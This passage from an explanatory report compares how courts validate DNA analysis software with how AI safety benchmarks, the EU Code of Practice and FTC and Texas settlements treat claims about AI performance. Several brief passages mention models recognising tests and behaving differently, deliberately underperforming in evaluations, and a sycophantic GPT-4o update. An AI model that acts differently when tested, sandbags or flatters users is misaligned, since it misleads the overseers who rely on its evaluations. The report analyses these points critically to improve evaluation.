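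An expert would have to run this test for the lawsuit, and in *Daubert* the Ninth Circuit was suspicious of research done for litigation. However, the National Academies point out that the court's suspicion concerned research on whether a substance can cause a harm in general. Nobody can investigate the cause of one person's injury before that injury happens. The parents' expert could further reduce the suspicion by using a published method and settling the marking instructions before seeing any results.

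Excluding an expert can hurt the parents much more than the developer. The parents have to prove their case, so the developer can still win without its expert. But if the judge excludes the parents' only expert on causation, the developer can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. In Joiner's case, the trial court excluded his experts and granted summary judgment to the companies that made the chemicals and transformers.

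## Validated software in court: DNA analysis and the testing of language models

Judges have already had to decide how far tests of a program support its use in a particular case. Some of the clearest rulings concern DNA analysis software. Laboratories test this software on samples they have made themselves, then use it on crime-scene samples, which may contain DNA from more people, or less DNA from each person, than the test samples.

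### Probabilistic genotyping

If several people have touched a gun, a swab from it may contain a mixture of their DNA. Analysts examine places on the genome, called loci, where people often differ. A person normally has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. Five alleles at one locus mean that at least three people contributed to the mixture, but there may have been four or more. Tiny samples are even harder to interpret, because some alleles don't show up and contamination can add others.

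Analysts used to compare such mixtures with a suspect's DNA by eye, and what they knew about the case could influence them. Probabilistic genotyping software instead considers many combinations of people who might have produced the mixture, and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. Reading it as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose that, before the DNA test, the suspect was one of 100,000 people equally likely to have contributed. The ratio raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, so the suspect probably did not contribute.

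How well DNA analysis software works depends on the sample. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that lists more than 20 factors, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and the presence of close relatives. It also mentions a 2016 case in which two leading programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

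### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading American scientists and engineers, reviewed several forensic methods. PCAST distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. Both are needed, because even a careful examiner can't make up for a method that hasn't been shown to work.

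Foundational validity covers only the conditions that researchers have studied. PCAST found clear evidence of it for DNA from one person and for simple mixtures. It called probabilistic genotyping promising for mixtures of more than two people. But according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, PCAST did not yet consider the method's foundational validity for these mixtures established in general. The Federal Judicial Center reports that PCAST suggested the software could reliably analyse mixtures of up to three people if each person supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

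An addendum of January 2017 changed this condition slightly. The passage quoted in the DFS Science Advisory Board's *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* requires the person of interest to supply at least 20% of the mixture. A suspect who supplied 25% of a mixture in which someone else supplied 7% would be outside the original range but inside the revised one. PCAST expected the range to grow as researchers published studies of harder mixtures.

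### United States v. Gissantaner

In 2015 police in Michigan found a pistol in a locked chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. The chest belonged to another resident, who had the only key. An earlier conviction made it a crime for Gissantaner to possess a gun, and the charge carried at least 15 years in prison. The case against him rested largely on DNA from the gun.

The state police laboratory analysed the mixture with a program called STRmix, which attributed 68% of the DNA to one person, 25% to a second and 7% to a third. The third person's share was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount of DNA in eight or nine cells. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner being that person.

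The trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two experts. Michael Coble thought the laboratory had used STRmix properly, but Dan Krane thought the sample fell below the range in which the laboratory had validated the program. He warned against assuming that a tool works outside its tested range. The laboratory then produced data on smaller samples, but Krane objected that its tables left out the likelihood ratios and the rates of false positives and false negatives. He wanted to know at what point analysts should stop trusting the program.

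In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2019), in the Western District of Michigan, Judge Neff excluded the result. She concluded that the evidence did not show adequate testing for a mixture like this one. She also gave weight to the shortage of research independent of the developers and the lack of controlling standards. But she stressed that she was not condemning probabilistic genotyping or STRmix in general.

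The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan and three other states, reversed her decision in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). It held that she had misapplied three of the *Daubert* factors, because a method with flawed tests is still testable, peer review does not require independent authors, and criticism from some scientists does not rule out general acceptance. The court also noted that Krane was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert.

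The appeals court's other reason, which matters more for benchmarks, was its finding that the laboratory had tested STRmix on smaller DNA contributions than the one on the gun.

| Mixture | Smallest contributor's share | Smallest contributor's DNA | Contributors known for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in the case | 7% | 49 picograms | No |
| Mixture made in the laboratory | 3.2% | 32 picograms | Yes |
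| Sample from an earlier criminal case | 4% | 10 picograms | No |

The FBI had also tested the program with contributions below both 7% and 49 picograms, and 31 laboratories had pooled their results in a peer-reviewed article that covered small contributors. The ruling therefore does not allow an expert to use software outside its tested range. The two courts disagreed about whether the sample was outside that range.

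Krane's objection to the tables still has merit. The tables show that the laboratory tested small contributions, but not how often STRmix wrongly matched someone at those levels. The appeals court left this to cross-examination. It was also puzzled that critics would trust STRmix's estimate that someone contributed 7% of the DNA but doubt its other results for that contributor. That argument is weaker than it looks, because estimating a contributor's share may be easier than identifying the contributor.

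The court relied on a study in which STRmix excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture. The program wrongly gave some support to including the other 0.9% (about 2,700 people), though mostly with low likelihood ratios. A chance match is much less likely at a ratio of 49 million, but a study of this size can't confirm that directly. Even if none of 300,000 independent comparisons produced a ratio that high, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such false matches would be about 1 in 100,000. Confidence in the 49 million figure therefore depends on the statistical model inside the program.

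A reliable match also would not prove that Gissantaner had held the gun. The court said so few cells might have reached it through a handshake or a shared kitchen object, and it left that question to the jury.

#### The same approach in 2026

The Sixth Circuit ruled before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, but its reasoning remains influential. In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit largely agreed with that reasoning and upheld the admission of results from a rival program, TrueAllele. The court required the government to show that the method was more likely than not reliable.

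A police laboratory could not determine whether Hunter Anderson's DNA was on a gun. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Cybergenetics ran five unaffiliated programs on the same data, and they gave similar ratios. The government also listed 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, including one with DNA mixtures from up to ten people. The government's expert, who founded Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies, but the court left that involvement to cross-examination.

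### People v. Williams

New York's courts use *Frye*. In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered DNA evidence against Cadman Williams, whom a jury had convicted over a fatal shooting in the Bronx in 2008. Standard testing had failed to link him to the gun.

The city medical examiner's office then used low copy number testing, which copies the DNA through 31 cycles instead of the usual 28. Each cycle at most doubles the DNA, so the three extra cycles produce up to eight times as many copies, but they also make the test more sensitive to contamination and chance gaps in the sample. The office analysed the result with its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which gave a likelihood ratio in the millions.

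Williams asked for a hearing on whether scientists accepted the two methods. The trial judge refused, relying on about ten earlier decisions for the DNA test. But those decisions went back to a single ruling, which had depended heavily on the office's own support for its process. The Court of Appeals held that repeating a questionable ruling does not make it stronger, and that scientists decide whether a method is accepted.

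Prosecutors had argued that low copy number testing was ordinary DNA testing with a few more cycles, and that FST used familiar statistics. The court refused to treat acceptance of a method's parts as acceptance of the method. It objected that, with FST, "the sole developer and the sole user are the same." The invented case about the teenager's chatbot raised the same question of what counts as the method.

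The defence also cited a laboratory in Texas that used low copy number testing only to identify missing people. Scientists can reasonably accept a method for finding leads but not for convicting someone.

The court held that the trial judge should have ordered a hearing, not that the two methods were unreliable. It upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong, including an eyewitness, video footage and testimony that Williams had admitted shooting someone.

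*Gissantaner* and *Williams* had different outcomes partly because more than 45 American laboratories used STRmix, while FST had only one user. The choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* doesn't fully explain the difference. In 2020, as the Sixth Circuit notes, a federal appeals court in New York found that FST was generally accepted. In 2022, New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele under *Frye*.

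### Where the comparison with benchmarks holds and fails

In both fields, the evidence has to cover the conditions of the case. The Michigan prosecutors could cite tests on DNA contributions smaller than the one on the gun. Using single prompts to judge how a model behaves in a teenager's long conversations is like validating DNA software on blood from one person and then applying it to a mixture from three.

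But success in a harder test is weaker evidence of a chatbot's safety than of DNA software's reliability. DNA analysis generally gets harder as the amount of DNA falls, so good results at 32 picograms suggest that the software also works at 49. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's safety changes as predictably with the length of a conversation. A model might behave well after 300 messages about homework and badly after 50 about food. Researchers also know many of the factors that affect DNA software and can measure them, but they are still finding out which factors affect a chatbot's safety in conversation.

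DNA laboratories also have the advantage of ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on the test. A technician who mixes the DNA of three volunteers knows who contributed, so a match to anyone else is an error. A grader, by contrast, has to judge whether a chatbot's reply about dieting is harmful, and doctors may disagree. Samples from earlier criminal cases are more like conversation logs, since they are realistic but nobody knows the true answer for certain.

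STRmix also applies the same calculation to a test sample from volunteers as to a sample from a gun. A language model may recognise the test and behave differently, or may have seen the test items during training. Developers of DNA software can still choose which studies to publish, and an update can change the results, so independent testing and a record of the version matter in both fields. But because a model may react to the test, a court should require more evidence from a benchmark than from a DNA validation study.

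### One language model grading another

A dispute in San Francisco concerns the use of language models as graders. According to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), a legal news report of 18 August, a proposed class of authors in a copyright suit asked a federal judge not to exclude their expert, who had used a language model to test whether an AI model memorises authors' styles and works. They argued that his reliance on a language model was no reason to exclude his opinion and that his method easily met the standard.

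The two parts of that opinion need different evidence. To check for memorised passages, an expert can compare the model's output with the books word by word, and needs a grader mainly for paraphrases. Claims about style can't be checked against the books in the same way. Two novels may resemble each other because one writer influenced the other or because both belong to the same genre, so a grader's finding that the styles are similar does not show where the similarity came from.

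An expert can test a grader much as a laboratory tests DNA software. The expert would run the grader on known copies and paraphrases of the authors' books and on passages by other writers in the same genres, then record how often it finds real copies and how often it reports copying where there is none. Ideally, the passages would resemble those in the case in length and subject.

Even a fairly accurate grader can mislead if real copies are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs contain copied text, and that the grader finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 outputs, it adds 495 false flags. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be correct. An expert who presented 585 cases of copying would be seriously mistaken, though people could largely correct the error by checking every flagged passage.

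Courts therefore have no good reason to exclude an expert automatically for using a language model as grader, but using one doesn't make the result trustworthy. Developers have some interest in this answer too, because they use such graders in their own safety reports. If an expert hasn't measured the grader's errors on material like that in the case, the testimony has the kind of analytical gap that led to exclusion in *Joiner*.

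### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, including those who rely on AI, but it may not apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a police employee who only pressed a button might present a facial recognition match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases and released it for public comment in August 2025.

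The proposed rule would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same opinion. The committee's May 2026 revision would also ordinarily require the party offering the output to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

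Rule 707 would not apply to the San Francisco expert or to an expert who testifies about a benchmark, because Rule 702 already covers expert witnesses. It also would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, or settle whether a recording is a deepfake, for which the committee is drafting separate language. In a chatbot injury case, parents would probably not have to satisfy Rule 707 to introduce their daughter's conversations, since they would offer the chatbot's words as part of what happened and not as expert opinion.

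The rule might apply if a developer had a non-expert employee present thousands of grades from a language model as proof that a chatbot was safe, because the grades would be AI output used in place of an expert's judgment. If a court applied the rule, the developer could not avoid the reliability test by choosing not to call an expert.

Under the committee's draft note, which is also relevant to benchmarks, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. The first point is close to Krane's argument in *Gissantaner*. The second gives independence more weight than the Sixth Circuit did, though only as a factor to consider.

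In public comments on the original proposal, some people thought the committee should wait because there was no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and the revised version refers to artificial intelligence instead. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary.

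On 7 May 2026, the committee agreed that the revised rule would need a new round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. It planned to have specialists in technology and law examine the draft first, at its autumn meeting, which would also help it decide whether a new rule was necessary.

### Who holds the evidence

OpenAI's researchers made better forecasts from recent conversations in the product than from public conversations. In a lawsuit, the developer has the product conversations, old versions of the model, and the records of its filters and monitoring, while the plaintiffs may have only their own transcripts.

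*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how a company's refusal to disclose evidence can stop a case. The company may insist that the other side first show why the material is necessary, which the other side can't do without seeing some of it. It may also cite trade secrets, the cost of disclosure or other users' privacy. Many of the cases in the study ended in settlement or dismissal before trial. When a case ends this way, a judge may never have to decide whether the developer's safety tests were reliable.

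Disputes over DNA software show that access can be hard to obtain. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A California court refused access in 2015, partly because published studies already described and validated the method. A New Jersey court ordered access in 2021, noting that TrueAllele's developer had helped write six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before the court.

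Refusing to disclose a program's code can conceal how it works, as happened with FST. A federal court ordered disclosure of FST's code in 2016. According to Cen and colleagues, an audit found that the program left out some less informative loci, an undocumented choice that researchers later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Analysts used FST in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017.

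However, being able to run a program can be more useful than having its source code. Abebe and colleagues point out that reading a program without running it reveals little about its error rates. They propose that defence lawyers choose test inputs that resemble the defendant's case and decide which errors to measure. In *Anderson*, the defence could use a computer running TrueAllele, along with about 27,000 DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code. The Third Circuit held that this access was enough to make the method testable without disclosure of the full source code.

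Running the system is even more important for language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. The parents in a chatbot case might not need a copy of the model if their expert could send prompts to the system as it was set up for their daughter. They could ask how many conversations the developer's monitoring flagged for encouraging dangerous diets, along with the grading instructions and an independent check of a sample, instead of asking for other users' conversations. This would protect privacy better than handing over the logs, but the count would leave out any such conversations that the monitoring failed to flag.

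Developers update and withdraw models. Once the version the daughter used is gone, no expert can test it, and results from its successor may be misleading. Her parents would therefore need to ask early for an order to preserve the model, its settings and the relevant logs. If the developer's expert cites a low rate of harm in real use, the judge could require the developer to let the parents' side examine the sample and grading behind that figure. Otherwise, their lawyer would have to cross-examine the expert on a number that only the developer could check.

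## Regulators and benchmark claims: the EU Code of Practice and three American settlements

People who sue an AI developer may never see the tests behind its safety claims, but a regulator can ask for them. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign it send their test results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In three American cases, agencies acted after companies had advertised AI products with figures or promises the agencies considered unsupported.

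### Evaluation rules in the EU Code

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules. The official English text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

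The Code lists other methods besides benchmarks, including simulations, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies such as the laboratory trial with novices, which test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Signatories must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which hardly any safety benchmarks are designed to find.

All these evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. A developer can show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs, measures of agreement between human graders, and precautions to keep test items out of the training data. External validity means the results are "suitably calibrated" to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

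The Code's examples of how to show external validity are much less demanding than its definition. They consist of documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. A developer could follow these examples by reporting that it tested only single prompts in English, without showing that the results predict what happens in real conversations. Comparing test results with rates measured in actual use, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, would be much better evidence.

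The Code's rules on how thoroughly to test are stricter. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and give it tools like those it will have in use. They also have to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

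Developers report all relevant results to the AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the Office can ask for more examples. Five examples can reveal only large problems. If a grader marks 10% of answers wrongly, five random examples have a 41% chance of including at least one of its mistakes.

After release, developers have to monitor the model and update their report if new evidence materially undermines the external validity of their tests. A developer that found misbehaviour at 20 times the rate it had forecast would have good reason to update. The Code could therefore lead developers to compare test scores with outcomes, but it doesn't explicitly require them to measure the same behaviour before and after release.

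### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and then makes a smaller, cheaper version. Repeating every test might be wasteful, so the Code lets the developer treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" than the old one, which it calls the safe reference model. The developer decides this separately for each systemic risk, and three conditions must hold:

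- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, all the new model's scores are no higher than the old model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
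- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. A model that qualifies for every identified risk is also exempt from the report updates required every six months for a company's most capable models. The developer still has to send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison. If the old model no longer counts as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

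A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but the Code exempts models that were already on the market when the chapter was published. A successor can therefore get a shortened assessment even if its reference model never had the full one. An exempt model still can't serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

### Risks that can rise while the scores stay level

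The rule depends on comparing two models, and tests usually support comparisons better than claims about a single model. The comparison is most convincing for dangers that depend on knowledge or skill. If a smaller model does worse than its predecessor on every test of biology and hacking, it is probably no more useful to an attacker.

Propensity is harder to cover in this way, because the required scores measure only capabilities. A developer could retrain a model to be more willing to manipulate users without changing its scores in programming or biology. For example, OpenAI's routine tests generally looked good before it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The third condition covers propensities, but only differences that the developer knows about, and it doesn't prescribe a test for them, so a developer may not know that a tendency it hasn't measured has changed.

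Equal scores also mean little when both models are close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a successor could be much better at cyberattacks without scoring higher. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such a test, although the Code doesn't mention saturation.

The risk can also change for reasons outside the model, such as which tools it can use and how many people use it. A flaw that affects one conversation in a million does more damage when the product has ten times as many users. The Code lists tools and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. But the third condition names only capabilities, propensities and safeguards, so a developer would have to address tools and user numbers under the first condition or as "other reasonable grounds".

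Chance also makes the comparison less certain. If two models each answer half of 400 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their true rates is about 7 percentage points either way, treating the two sets of answers as independent. The new model could therefore be noticeably better. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 19,000 questions per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. The Code directs developers to set a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, but doesn't give a figure.

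Without a margin for error, on the other hand, hardly any model would qualify. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the old one, and the developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks where ties are rare. The new model has an even chance of scoring lower on each, so the chance that it scores lower on all ten is about 1 in 1,000. The margin therefore largely determines which models qualify, and the developer is the first to judge how large it should be.

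Companies normally want high capability scores, but in this comparison, low scores for the new model save the developer work. Testing the new model less thoroughly would help it qualify. The Code's rules on drawing out a model's full ability should prevent this, and the AI Office could check by asking whether the developer tested both models with equal effort.

The public can't easily find out how companies have used the provision since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Signatories usually have to publish a summary of their report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but not for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The same comparison can therefore exempt a model from both independent testing and public reporting, which leaves the AI Office as the main outside check.

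### Workado and the 98% detector

Workado, an Arizona company, offered a $49-a-month subscription to a tool meant to detect AI-written text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, issued a *Complaint* alleging that Workado had not built the underlying model or tested the tool on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers usually submitted.

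Two students in Norway had made the model for a bachelor's thesis. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On Hugging Face, they report 98.2% accuracy on such summaries. The complaint alleges that Workado took its figure from the students' tests on academic text. The students also tested the model on other kinds of text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

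The last two figures are easy to confuse. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who called the tool no better than a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, which excludes its results on human writing. If the 74.5% comes from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human texts, compared with half for a coin toss. The tool would then have been far better than a coin toss overall, though still far less accurate than advertised, and it would have been right about AI-written text only slightly more than half the time.

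There was no evidence that the result for research summaries also held for marketing copy or for text from systems other than ChatGPT. Discovering the failure didn't require a new experiment, because the students had already published the less favourable results.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 allows Workado to make claims about how well its detection products work only if they are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must keep its test data and any documents on how it avoided overlap between training and test data and why the test data suit the expected uses. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file annual compliance reports for several years. The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088. Workado admitted the facts needed to establish the FTC's jurisdiction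 but otherwise neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which no court tried.

The proposed order was stricter in one respect. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it would have required Workado to post the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one by name. Customers therefore have to rely on the FTC to inspect the evidence.

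### Pieces Technologies and the rate of severe errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a confident statement that is false. For example, a summary might list an allergy the patient doesn't have. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that his investigation had found the company's accuracy claims deceptive.

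The meaning of such a rate depends on what the company counts. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to 54 of them could contain a severe error. If it is per statement and each summary contains 50 statements, there could be up to 2,700 such errors. Hospitals would also need to know which errors Pieces considers severe and who looked for them.

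To show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding a single one (by the 3/n rule for tests without failures). If its reviewers missed half of all severe errors, it would need twice as many summaries. A company could reach that number by checking summaries from ordinary use, but a small benchmark couldn't support the claim even if it found no errors.

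The settlement deals mainly with these missing explanations. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces must either define any such metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. An auditor would provide stronger evidence. An explanation would let a hospital see that "severe" had an unusual meaning, for example, but the hospital would still have to trust the company's count. Pieces must also make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

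Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces said it could ask to end it after one year. The National Law Review notes that the agreement contains no civil penalties, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

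The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which must be filed with a district court and approved by it, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*. That approval is not a verdict on the allegations, and there was no trial, so the dispute over the rate remains open. Anyone could compare Workado's advertisement with the students' results, but outsiders can't check Pieces's rate without the company's records.

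### IntelliVision and "zero" bias

IntelliVision makes facial recognition software used in products such as home security systems (Hunton, *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*). The company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that results from NIST, which tests facial recognition software, undermined the claims. The article also reports that IntelliVision trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, rather than the millions of faces it advertised.

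To support a claim about bias, a company has to measure errors separately for each group, since high average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. It also has to count both kinds of error, since a door lock may fail to recognise its owner or mistake a stranger for the owner. A lock that shuts out male and female owners equally often could still let in strangers more often when the owner is a woman.

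No test of a finite number of people can establish that the difference between groups is exactly zero. Suppose software makes 10 errors in 1,000 attempts by men and 10 in 1,000 attempts by women. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% interval for the true difference extends nearly 0.9 percentage points in either direction. Since the average error rate is only 1%, one group's true rate could be considerably higher than the other's. The company could truthfully report the two rates and their uncertainty, but even a measured difference of zero would not justify a claim of "zero bias".

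The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video couldn't fool its software. A test with a few printed photographs wouldn't show whether an intruder could succeed with a better screen or a different angle, just as a test of a chatbot on a few familiar attacks wouldn't show how it handles other attacks.

The settlement prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. According to Quartz, the company must also have competent and reliable testing to support its claims. The FTC finalised the order in January 2025, and it lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

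### Competent and reliable evidence compared with expert testimony

The Workado order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results." This definition is close to the *Frye* standard, but it also covers the concerns about data and application that judges consider under Rule 702.

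| | Workado order | Rule 702 |
|---|---|---|
| When the evidence must exist | When the company makes its claim | When the judge decides whether to admit the opinion |
| Who must have it | The company making the claim | The party offering the expert |
| General acceptance | Part of the definition | One factor among several |
| Match between test and use | The company must keep documents on why the test data suit the expected uses | The opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the case |
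| Consequence of failure | A possible civil penalty | The jury doesn't hear the opinion |

The difference in timing matters most for a developer. An expert can run new tests after a lawsuit begins, and good results may make their opinion admissible. A company under an order like Workado's violates it by making a claim without evidence, even if a later test shows the claim was true.

The order also requires the company to consider "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so it can't quote a good result and ignore a bad one from the same study. A court can also exclude an expert's testimony under Rule 702 for selecting evidence this way.

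General acceptance may be difficult to establish for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), considers the standards for evidence about AI performance still unsettled, but expects companies to need information about both training and testing. If experts haven't agreed on how to infer a chatbot's safety from its refusal rate, a developer would be sensible to advertise the refusal rate and test conditions without calling the chatbot safe.

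The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is a much lower standard than it must meet to win the case. A judge applying Rule 702 has to find, after hearing from both sides, that the expert's methods and conclusions are more likely than not reliable. The three settlements are therefore good evidence of what regulators object to, but weak evidence of how a court would rule on the same claims.

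Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its products to independent testing. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records sufficient. This was defensible for Workado, since published test results had already exposed the problem. Independent testing would be more valuable for a claim like Pieces's, where the company holds all the data. The EU Code normally requires outside evaluators, but only for the most advanced models, which excludes small specialised tools like Workado's.

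Each of the three settlements binds only the company that agreed to it, and none concerned a safety benchmark for a chatbot. But the reasoning in the Workado case would also apply to a developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers and cited its refusal of 400 single requests as evidence. The FTC could ask for evidence about long conversations with teenagers, and it could call the claim unsubstantiated without showing that the chatbot was dangerous.

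Texas reads its own law even more broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that the state claims it can act against a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. They cite the state's suit against the gaming company Roblox, which isn't about benchmark scores. On the state's reading, a developer could be sued over a safety claim in a technical report that no customer had read, though a company could challenge that interpretation in court.
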